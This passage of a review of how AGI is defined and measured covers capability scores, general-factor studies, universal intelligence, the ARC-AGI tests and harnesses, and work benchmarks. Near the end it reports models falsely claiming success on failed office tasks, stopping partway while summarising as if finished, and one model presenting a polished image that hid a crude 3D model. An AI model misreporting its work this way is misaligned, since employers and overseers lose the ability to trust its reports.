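Fourati's final score is the average height of the whole curve as *p* runs from −1 to 1, rather than the value in any one row. For these numbers, the average is 23%. Fourati reports 24% because the calculation started from a total of 58%, one point more than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%.

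The result depends heavily on the one millionth. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in memory storage instead of zero, its arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57% to 57.1%, but its geometric mean would have jumped from 15% to 39%, and Fourati's final score from 23% to about 36%. So over a third of the gap between the ordinary average and Fourati's score comes from the difference between 0% and 1% in memory storage.

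Fourati offers some outside support for GPT-5's score of 24%, which is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on different tests don't share a unit. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, scoring 6 out of 10 when someone else scores 4 doesn't make you 50% better at maths. The same GPT-5 would have scored lower on a harder version of ARC-AGI-2.

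Hendrycks and colleagues had already acknowledged that the total could be misleading. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero in memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power, and recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

That seems right, because the best way to average the scores depends on the task. If a task needs every ability in turn, the weakest one limits performance, so a low value of *p* makes sense. If a task needs only three of the ten, the other seven scores are irrelevant whichever formula is used.

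Equal weights are open to the same criticism. A system that can't hear but has perfect scores in every other domain gets 90%, the same as the system with amnesia, although deafness would be a much smaller handicap in most office work. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Moderate changes to the weights don't change the scores dramatically. For example, if memory storage counted for a fifth of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get 51%.

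### Whether an uneven system can still do the work

People routinely work around weaknesses in AI systems. A model that can't store new memories can reread a long record of earlier work each time, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. If the model can complete a task with this kind of help, it isn't obvious why the missing ability should count against it.

Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. They argue that rereading a long record takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context, and that looking things up can't replace learning from private experience.

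Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the parts. They admit that this complicates the results. If a model is allowed to search the web during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They would at least require that the humans in the comparison get the same tools.

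The claim about long tasks looks weaker than it did in 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, launched a benchmark that lets models work alone for weeks to rebuild real programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. Epoch AI reported that the best model had scored 56% by July. Programming may be unusually easy for a system with poor memory, since most of what it needs to remember is in the code it has already written. Still, the kind of system that scored zero on memory storage a year earlier could now do a good deal of work on very long projects.

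Neither group claims that its measure forecasts employment. Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition is of "human-level AI", not "economy-level AI". They reject profit as a test because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. Burnell and colleagues write that ability tests can't replace trials of a system in the job it will do, and that researchers still need to find out how each faculty affects practical work.

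Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish AGI from "Recursive AI", meaning AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. Recursive AI could arrive before or after AGI. It could come first because the AGI score includes abilities that an AI researcher doesn't need, such as rhythm and musical judgement, which are worth 2 of the 100 points.

### Human tests, machine test-takers

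Even a complete set of scores might mean something different for a machine than for a person. A short vocabulary test is informative about a person because people with large vocabularies tend to do well on other mental tests, and because *g* predicts how people do at school and work. Those links may not hold for a language model, which may have learned its vocabulary from more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that many human tests may not measure the intended ability in computers, so researchers must check that a test is suitable before using it.

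*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the strongest version of this objection. It attributes the human general factor to shared brain resources, genes and processing efficiency, and argues that any such factor in language models comes from unrelated causes, such as correlations in their training data. The paper presents this as a theorem, which mostly restates the claim in symbols. Its evidence includes a 50-question knowledge test on which all eight models got a perfect score. It calculates the probability of this by chance as about 1 in 10¹²⁰, which assumes that the models were guessing. A simpler explanation is that the test was too easy.

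Hendrycks and colleagues address a milder form of the worry. They treat passing any particular set of questions as necessary but not sufficient, and advise graders to reword questions in case a model has trained on them. Rewording guards against memorised answers, but it doesn't establish that a machine's score on one test predicts what else it can do. Researchers can investigate that by comparing many models on many tests.

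### A general factor in machines

Several groups have made that comparison and agree that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. The more interesting questions are how strong the pattern is, what causes it, and whether it is fading.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected the scores of 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. The data were complete for 19 models and 5 benchmarks. Krakauer used principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the single combination of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between models. This combination accounted for 90% of the differences. The corresponding figure in humans is usually 40–60%.

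Part of that is simply progress, because a 2025 model beats a 2023 model at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the figure fell to 77%. Other studies give similar results:

- Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Krakauer puts their sample at 591 models.
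- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.
- Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically.

The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is much weaker. On four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92% of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% for those released from September 2024 onwards, after companies began building models that reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from just four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm a second factor. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time, in order of release, the general factor's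 share stayed above 90% throughout.

Benchmark scores seem to reflect more than the general factor. Krakauer found that, once that factor is removed, scores on advanced mathematics correlate with those on graduate-level science, while scores on simple arithmetic problems correlate with those on writing code. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one dominant dimension across 39 benchmarks and a smaller second one, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements about the number of factors to the changing sets of models that researchers compare and to benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

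Krakauer concludes that AI is not moving towards AGI, because its abilities are spreading out along more dimensions. That follows only if "general intelligence" means a strong correlation between abilities, as it does for many psychologists. Morris and Hendrycks use the term for a high level across many abilities, and that level can rise while the correlation weakens. If one company's models specialise in science and another's in programming, the correlation weakens, even if every model is better at everything than any model was the year before.

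A general factor describes differences between models, so an ability that every model lacks can't affect it. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero in long-term memory storage. If researchers had included that domain in their comparisons and every model had scored zero, the general factor would have looked just as strong, even though none of the models could store long-term memories.

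## Definitions by ability to learn: universal intelligence and the ARC-AGI tests

A system can do well on a test of reasoning or mathematics because it has practised on thousands of similar questions. Some researchers therefore define intelligence as the ability to handle situations that nobody prepared the system for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the disagreement over how to define intelligence back to the founders of AI research. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, and the chess computer Deep Blue met that standard. John McCarthy's view, according to a later paraphrase, was that machines should do tasks they have never seen, which Deep Blue could not do because it could only play chess.

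### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter boiled down many existing definitions to one idea: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different environments. An environment is anything the agent can act in and get rewards from, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is

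Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(π, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- Υ(π), the result, is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(π, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment *μ*, between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
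- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit.

Suppose *E* contains only two environments. The shortest program for a guessing game takes 2 bits and the shortest for a chess-like game takes 5 (real programs are far longer), so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. A generalist has an expected reward of 0.8 in the guessing game and 0.4 in the chess-like game, so it scores 0.8/4 + 0.4/32 = 0.21. A specialist has expected rewards of 0.1 and 1.0 in the same games, so it scores 0.1/4 + 1/32 = 0.06. The specialist plays the harder, chess-like game perfectly, but this adds only 1/32 to its score.

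Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. When an intelligence test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next. With this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do best.

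Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. Finding *K* would require checking whether any shorter program describes the same environment, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives this, the halting problem, as the reason the measure is incomputable. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests testing agents on a large sample of environments and replacing *K* with something computable, possibly a measure that also counts a program's running time.

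A practical substitute would still face a deeper problem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language with chess pieces built in, the chess-like game might take 2 bits and the guessing game 5. The specialist would then score 0.25 and the generalist only 0.13, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But every bit doubles or halves a weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes it about a millionfold. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, with a suitable choice of language, any single environment can determine an agent's score almost completely. Choosing the simplest possible language, as Legg and Hutter suggested, would at least stop people from picking one to favour a particular agent.

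### Chollet's correction for knowledge and practice

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent gets, regardless of how it became able to get it. François Chollet, who was at Google when he wrote his 2019 paper, thinks it matters how a system gained its skill. He argues that with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task without showing much about what it could do elsewhere. It is reasonable to infer general intelligence from a person's skill at chess, because nobody is born knowing the game. A chess program's skill isn't evidence that the program has general intelligence, because the skill came from its programmers' intelligence.

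Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system uses its prior knowledge and experience to learn new skills across a stated range of tasks. Suppose two people both win 60% of their games at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten practice games and the other after a thousand. They are equally skilled, but the quicker learner seems more intelligent. That conclusion could be wrong if the quicker learner already knew a similar game, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge, or if the slower learner's test was less like the practice games, which he calls greater generalisation difficulty. A fair comparison has to allow for both, as well as for the amount of practice.

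To control for prior knowledge, Chollet wanted tests to rely only on what people probably know from birth. He based his list of this knowledge on Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. The list covers objects and how they move, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. Such a test can't use words, or even arrows, because people have to learn what they mean.

Chollet offered this as a definition that people could build a test on, without claiming it was the only correct one. The same paper introduced the test.

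### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill the inside of every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one helps little with the next.

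People find these puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition, two people scored 97% and 98% on version 1's private puzzles, and together they solved all of them. AI systems did badly for years, but then took less time to reach high scores on each new version.

| Version | Launch | The solver's task | AI scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | Work out a rule from a few examples | 33% in mid-2024; 55.5% in December 2024; 98.5% in June 2026 |
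| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with harder rules | 54% in December 2025; 89% in June 2026; 96% in November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.26% at launch; 7.8% in July 2026; 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

The 2024 figures come from ARC Prize (2024), the foundation that runs the tests. They describe that year's competition, whose entrants had limited computing power. Most later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists commercial models. The figures don't all come from the same set of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.

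Version 2 also used grid puzzles, and at least two members of the public with no special training had solved each one. ARC Prize reported that in December 2025 the best commercial model solved 37.6% of them at $2.20 per puzzle, while a system that repeatedly refined another model's answers solved 54% at $30 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later four competition teams passed 85% without internet access, and that the winner scored 91.25%.

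Version 3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions, rules or stated goal (ARC Prize, 2026) and has to apply what it learns to harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so a system that finishes every game by inefficient trial and error scores well below 100%. Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition, because actions measure experience.

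The launch announcement said that humans score 100%, which means that people can solve every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored only 48%.

After the later results, Chollet said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast of AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Some of the gain may come from companies training their models for the test. Even when the test puzzles are private, developers can train a model on thousands of similar ones, and Chollet had warned about raising scores this way.

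### Astra's two scores

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the AGI claims of September 2026, with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what information the model receives and keeps. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting.

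| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
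| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Memory made much more difference than reasoning effort. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7% with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter runs also cost less at every setting, probably because Astra didn't have to work out the same game repeatedly.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed the level. Because this excludes people who gave up, the baseline reflects a somewhat better player than the median person who tried. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected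 AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game.

Astra wasn't cost-efficient. Its 99.9% run cost roughly $19,000. Human testers cost about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said when it launched version 3 of its ARC-AGI test that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra got an effectively perfect score. The test's games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people have to learn. Gary Marcus took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calling the result impressive but arguing that the key question was how robust the ability is.

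### Whether the adapter is part of the system

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats 62.7% as the model's score on the benchmark's own software and credits the rest to the adapter. OpenAI had argued the opposite in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on. Switching it on for the test, and summarising old moves instead of dropping them, raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

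OpenAI obviously prefers the higher number, but its argument is good. The adapter lets the model use its own earlier thoughts, as every human tester could use theirs, and it contains no information about the games. A person who forgot all their reasoning after each move would probably do very badly, but few people would conclude that the person couldn't learn.

The standard harness still measures how well a model decides what to write down, and some models are much better at this than others. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on it and 100% with an adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on it and 97.5% with an adapter. Good notes can also help a smaller model score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on a smaller open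 model that keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for version 3.

So the higher score is the better guide to the performance Astra's users will get, and the standard score is better for comparing models under identical conditions. It makes less sense to include the results ARC Prize got with a harness that let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, plan combat and predict patrols. Unlike the adapter, this harness gave Astra tools that the human testers didn't have, so ARC Prize attributes the results to the model and its tools together.

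### How much learning came before the test

The count of actions starts when the game does, so it leaves out earlier learning. By then Astra has trained on an enormous amount of material, while a person has had a few decades of ordinary life. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has pointed out that people learn from far less data than language models need. Someone who read 300 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 4 billion words in 80 years, so each trillion words of training text equals about 240 such lifetimes of reading.

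One reply is that evolution did the equivalent of training for us, but Chollet thinks this can explain only a little, because genes pass on information very slowly and only about features of the world that stay the same for a very long time. He also wrote that a test built on Core Knowledge shouldn't be used for AI systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. A model trained on much of the internet starts with far more knowledge than that, whether one calls it prior knowledge or experience. By the 2019 definition, then, Astra's results show that it learns new games efficiently given everything it already knew, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person overall.

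However, a model may not need large amounts of text to solve this kind of puzzle. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in the 2025 competition scored lower, although it probably used a much larger model, but the two scores come from different sets of puzzles.

Needing hundreds of lifetimes of reading is a serious defect if the definition is meant for a theory of intelligence. It matters less for predicting what AI will do, because a company pays for the training once and every copy starts with what was learned. Inefficient learning would still limit AI where there is little to learn from, such as in a new field with few published findings.

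### General at what?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the comparison with people altogether, because they don't think people are general. One of them is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. They argue that evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that people call themselves general because they can't see which abilities they lack.

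Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that no brain has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides are right about the facts, since a mind can be able to learn anything in principle but almost nothing in practice. They disagree about whether "general" should refer to what a mind can learn in principle or in practice.

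The group proposes aiming instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to beat humans at anything important they do and can also do useful things that humans can't. They would measure progress by how fast a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's idea. They object that Chollet's definition calls human intelligence general, though he admits it is general only in a limited sense. This is mainly a complaint about the word, since he says explicitly that intelligence is relative to a range of tasks. They also call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system can do well in every computable environment, but Legg and Hutter don't require that. Their formula gives each system a score, and one system can score higher than another without being good at everything.

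Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. Legg and Hutter avoid that result by giving simple environments more weight. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence avoids it by covering only important tasks, so someone has to decide which tasks are important.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every definition of AGI has to make this choice. Calling a system AGI requires specifying a family of tasks, how often each comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. Without these, Majumdar argues, the claim is undefined rather than false. In the two-environment example above, changing the weights alone reversed which agent was more intelligent.

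Majumdar also argues that a very small change in the mix of tasks can change whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose AGI requires success on 95% of tasks, and a system succeeds on 95.5%. If the tasks it fails become one percentage point more common, its score drops to 94.5% and it is no longer AGI. The system's performance has barely changed, so the problem is mostly the sharp threshold. A system that fails on tasks almost identical in appearance to ones it can do would be more worrying, since nobody would know to test for them. *PotARCin* (2026) looks for such failures using the original ARC puzzles, testing whether a model that has found a rule can use it again in closely related tasks.

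Majumdar also argues that no computer program, including the AI itself, can reliably decide for every system whether that system is AGI, and concludes that self-improvement is ill-posed if it relies on an AI certifying its own generality. Similar limits apply to almost any interesting claim about what software will do, and engineers rely on testing instead. An AI that improves AI wouldn't need to certify generality either. It would only have to find out whether the new version does better research than the old one. The relevant tasks for that comparison are those of an AI company, where projects can last for months and nobody scores each move.

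## The remote-worker definition

Many forecasters prefer comparing AI with an employee to scoring its intelligence. Under the remote-worker definition, an AI is general if it can do the jobs people do through a computer, including long projects. A remote employee receives instructions, files and messages on a screen and sends work back the same way, so an AI with the same accounts could do the job without a body.

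### From the employment test to the drop-in worker

Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer at Stanford University, proposed a broader version in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). He wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". AI programs would pass by doing the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction they could do acceptably would measure progress. Nilsson hoped researchers would build general systems that could learn one job after another, rather than a separate program for each job.

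Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same idea when they surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. They asked when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Katja Grace and colleagues kept the term in their surveys from 2016 onwards, but required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

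Small changes in wording had large effects on the answers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Both forecasts are now out of date, but the 69-year gap is a good reason to check how a question was worded before relying on anyone's date for AGI.

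*Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, popularized the phrase "drop-in remote worker". He imagined an AI that joins a company as a new hire would, messages colleagues, uses the company's software, and works independently for weeks to finish a project. Companies have to do a lot of tedious engineering to get value from weaker AI, but they could put a drop-in worker straight into an existing job. Aschenbrenner therefore thought that AI's economic effect might jump when such workers arrived, because companies would still be integrating the weaker systems.

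METR's *AGI*, a short guide to the term, defines it as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months. This standard is harder to meet than Nilsson's test because it requires expert-level work, but easier because it leaves out physical jobs. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, used a milder standard in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026), comparing AI with most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He judged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by that standard, since it was still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks.

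### How many jobs, and on what terms

People who use the remote-worker definition put the threshold anywhere from 10% of remote jobs to all of them. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of all wages, could be done entirely from home. By that estimate, 10% of remote jobs is about 4% of all jobs, 50% is about 18%, and 95% is about 35%.

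So an AI that did every fully remote job in America, and nothing else, would still fall short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter, whether measured by jobs or wages. Counting the computer tasks in other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping, would bring it closer. METR's wording includes these tasks because it refers to non-physical work rather than remote jobs.

The thresholds also measure different things. A few narrow products, such as ones for customer support and translation, might be enough to reach 10%, which would matter a lot to the economy but wouldn't be evidence that AI is very general. It is hard to see how AI could reach 50% without being fairly general. At 95% or above, whether AI meets the threshold starts to depend on whatever unusual jobs are left, and AI could transform the economy years before it gets there.

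Automating a given percentage of tasks is also much easier than automating the same percentage of jobs. Suppose each job consists of 20 kinds of task, and AI can do 95% of all kinds. If the kinds it can't do are scattered at random among jobs, AI can do every part of only about 36% of jobs (0.95^20). In practice those kinds probably cluster in certain jobs, so AI could fully do more of the others. But where AI can't do the whole job, a company that wants to replace a worker still has to find someone or something to do the remaining tasks.

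Cost is one of two conditions that matter about as much as the threshold. Grace and colleagues require machines to be cheaper than people, while METR doesn't include price in its definition. An AI that does a $200 job for $2,000 would be a scientific achievement, but employers would have little reason to use it.

The other condition is how much help the AI gets. If engineers spend six months building custom software that lets a model process one company's invoices, they deserve much of the credit. But human contractors also get help, including a brief, a login and someone to ask. The fairest rule is probably to give the AI only what a new employee would get, which is close to what Epoch AI did when it tested AI on its own staff's work.

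### Tests of real work

No test covers the whole range of remote jobs, but the table shows five that come fairly close. Their percentages measure different things, so a higher score on one test than on another doesn't mean that AI is closer to doing that kind of work.

| Test | Work | What the score counts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields | Projects where human judges find the AI's result at least as good as a professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5, 2026) |
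| GDPval | Separate tasks from 44 occupations | Comparisons in which experts rate the AI's work as good as a professional's or better | 70.9% (GPT-5.2, December 2025) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long computer tasks that involve several programs | Progress on each task, with partial credit | 72.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| AutomationBench | Office tasks across 47 simulated business apps | Tasks with every scored check passed | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
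| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Requirements met, on average | 65% (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether an AI can finish a paid project alone. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. The average project is 25 hours of work worth about $580, though Scale AI, the data company that co-created the test, puts the median at around 11.5 hours and $200. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover.

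The AI works for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI plays a demanding client and sends the work back until it is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result rose in less than a year from 2.5% at the test's release to 15.8% for Fable 5. Astra and Fable 5.2 came out after those results. Fable 5's work was usually below professional standard, and none of the three examples the center displayed would have been acceptable as finished work.

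Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each of these projects. If it had spent the full budget every time, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, not including the cost of paying someone to pick out the acceptable ones. That is well above the average price of the human work. A client would save money by giving it only the kinds of project it does well.

Models do much better on GDPval. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, but the same model completed only 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The two tests cover different occupations, and the index includes a lot of design and animation, which are hard for models. GDPval also divides jobs into separate tasks and supplies the materials for each. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that high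 scores wouldn't imply end-to-end automation of digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. This objection applies to the index too, since freelance clients usually write down what they want.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the model's scores on OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench. Astra scored 72.6% on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access, but the score includes partial credit, so it may not have finished that share of them. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement also reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, another test that tries to cover many kinds of work.

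In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing which fields to test by share of the economy or from a US government list of occupations, as GDPval and Agents' Last Exam do. They would test only the fields where leading models will matter most, such as chip design and AI research, because many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. They were promoting their own test, which takes this approach. The approach makes sense for tracking the models' economic value, but it would be a poor way to find out whether AI can do the vast majority of non-physical work, because it leaves out industries such as government and real estate.

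### What makes office work hard

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives a worked example of messy office work. A colleague writes that the company has just closed the Meridian Corp deal and asks the AI to mark it as won and notify the right team. The sales database contains three deals with nearly identical names. The spreadsheets for exchange rates and customer size categories each have an old row and a new one. The policy on which team to notify is in an email that the request doesn't include. A second team also needs to be notified because of an urgent complaint, which is filed under the customer's parent company.

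None of this is intellectually difficult. The AI has to convert €120,000 to dollars at the newer rate of 1.30, which gives $156,000. But software then runs six checks, and the AI fails the task if it fails any of the six. Three of them confirm that it did not email the wrong teams. A model that passed each check 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete the task only 53% of the time.

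Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath maths test, scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. An exam question usually contains everything needed to answer it, or relies on public knowledge learned in training. An office task relies on private information scattered across inboxes and spreadsheets, some of it wrong, and the worker has to realise that something is missing before looking for it. Zapier, which runs AutomationBench, reports that models often give up after a first search finds nothing, or process part of a list and then write a summary as if they had finished.

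Training probably widens the gap. Developers can generate huge numbers of mathematics problems and let software check the answers, but it is much harder to score whether a chart is clear or an experiment is worth running. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) similarly argues that tests tend to cover work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for them.

Models are also bad at noticing their own failures. In one analysis that Zapier cites, Anthropic's Opus reported success in 72% of the cases where it had failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Google's Gemini in 91%. An employer can work around a worker who often says "I couldn't do this", but one who reports success either way needs someone to check everything, which uses up much of the saving.

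Having another AI check the work doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and untextured. To catch that, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of computer use that models have difficulty with. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them.

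On the index, AI success rates didn't fall as the time a professional needed for a project rose. Time horizons, which measure AI by the length of task it can complete, therefore seem to fit this kind of work poorly. Models could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

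Epoch AI came closest to treating models as new employees. In February 2026, its *How close is AI to taking my job?* argued that benchmarks such as GDPval were a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI could do people's jobs. Anson Ho, who wrote it, tried to automate his own tasks instead, and the AI failed all of them.

For the larger test in October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account, and about the same context as a new hire would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

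The top models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements, and a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models did best at coding and data analysis. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to follow, it put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read.

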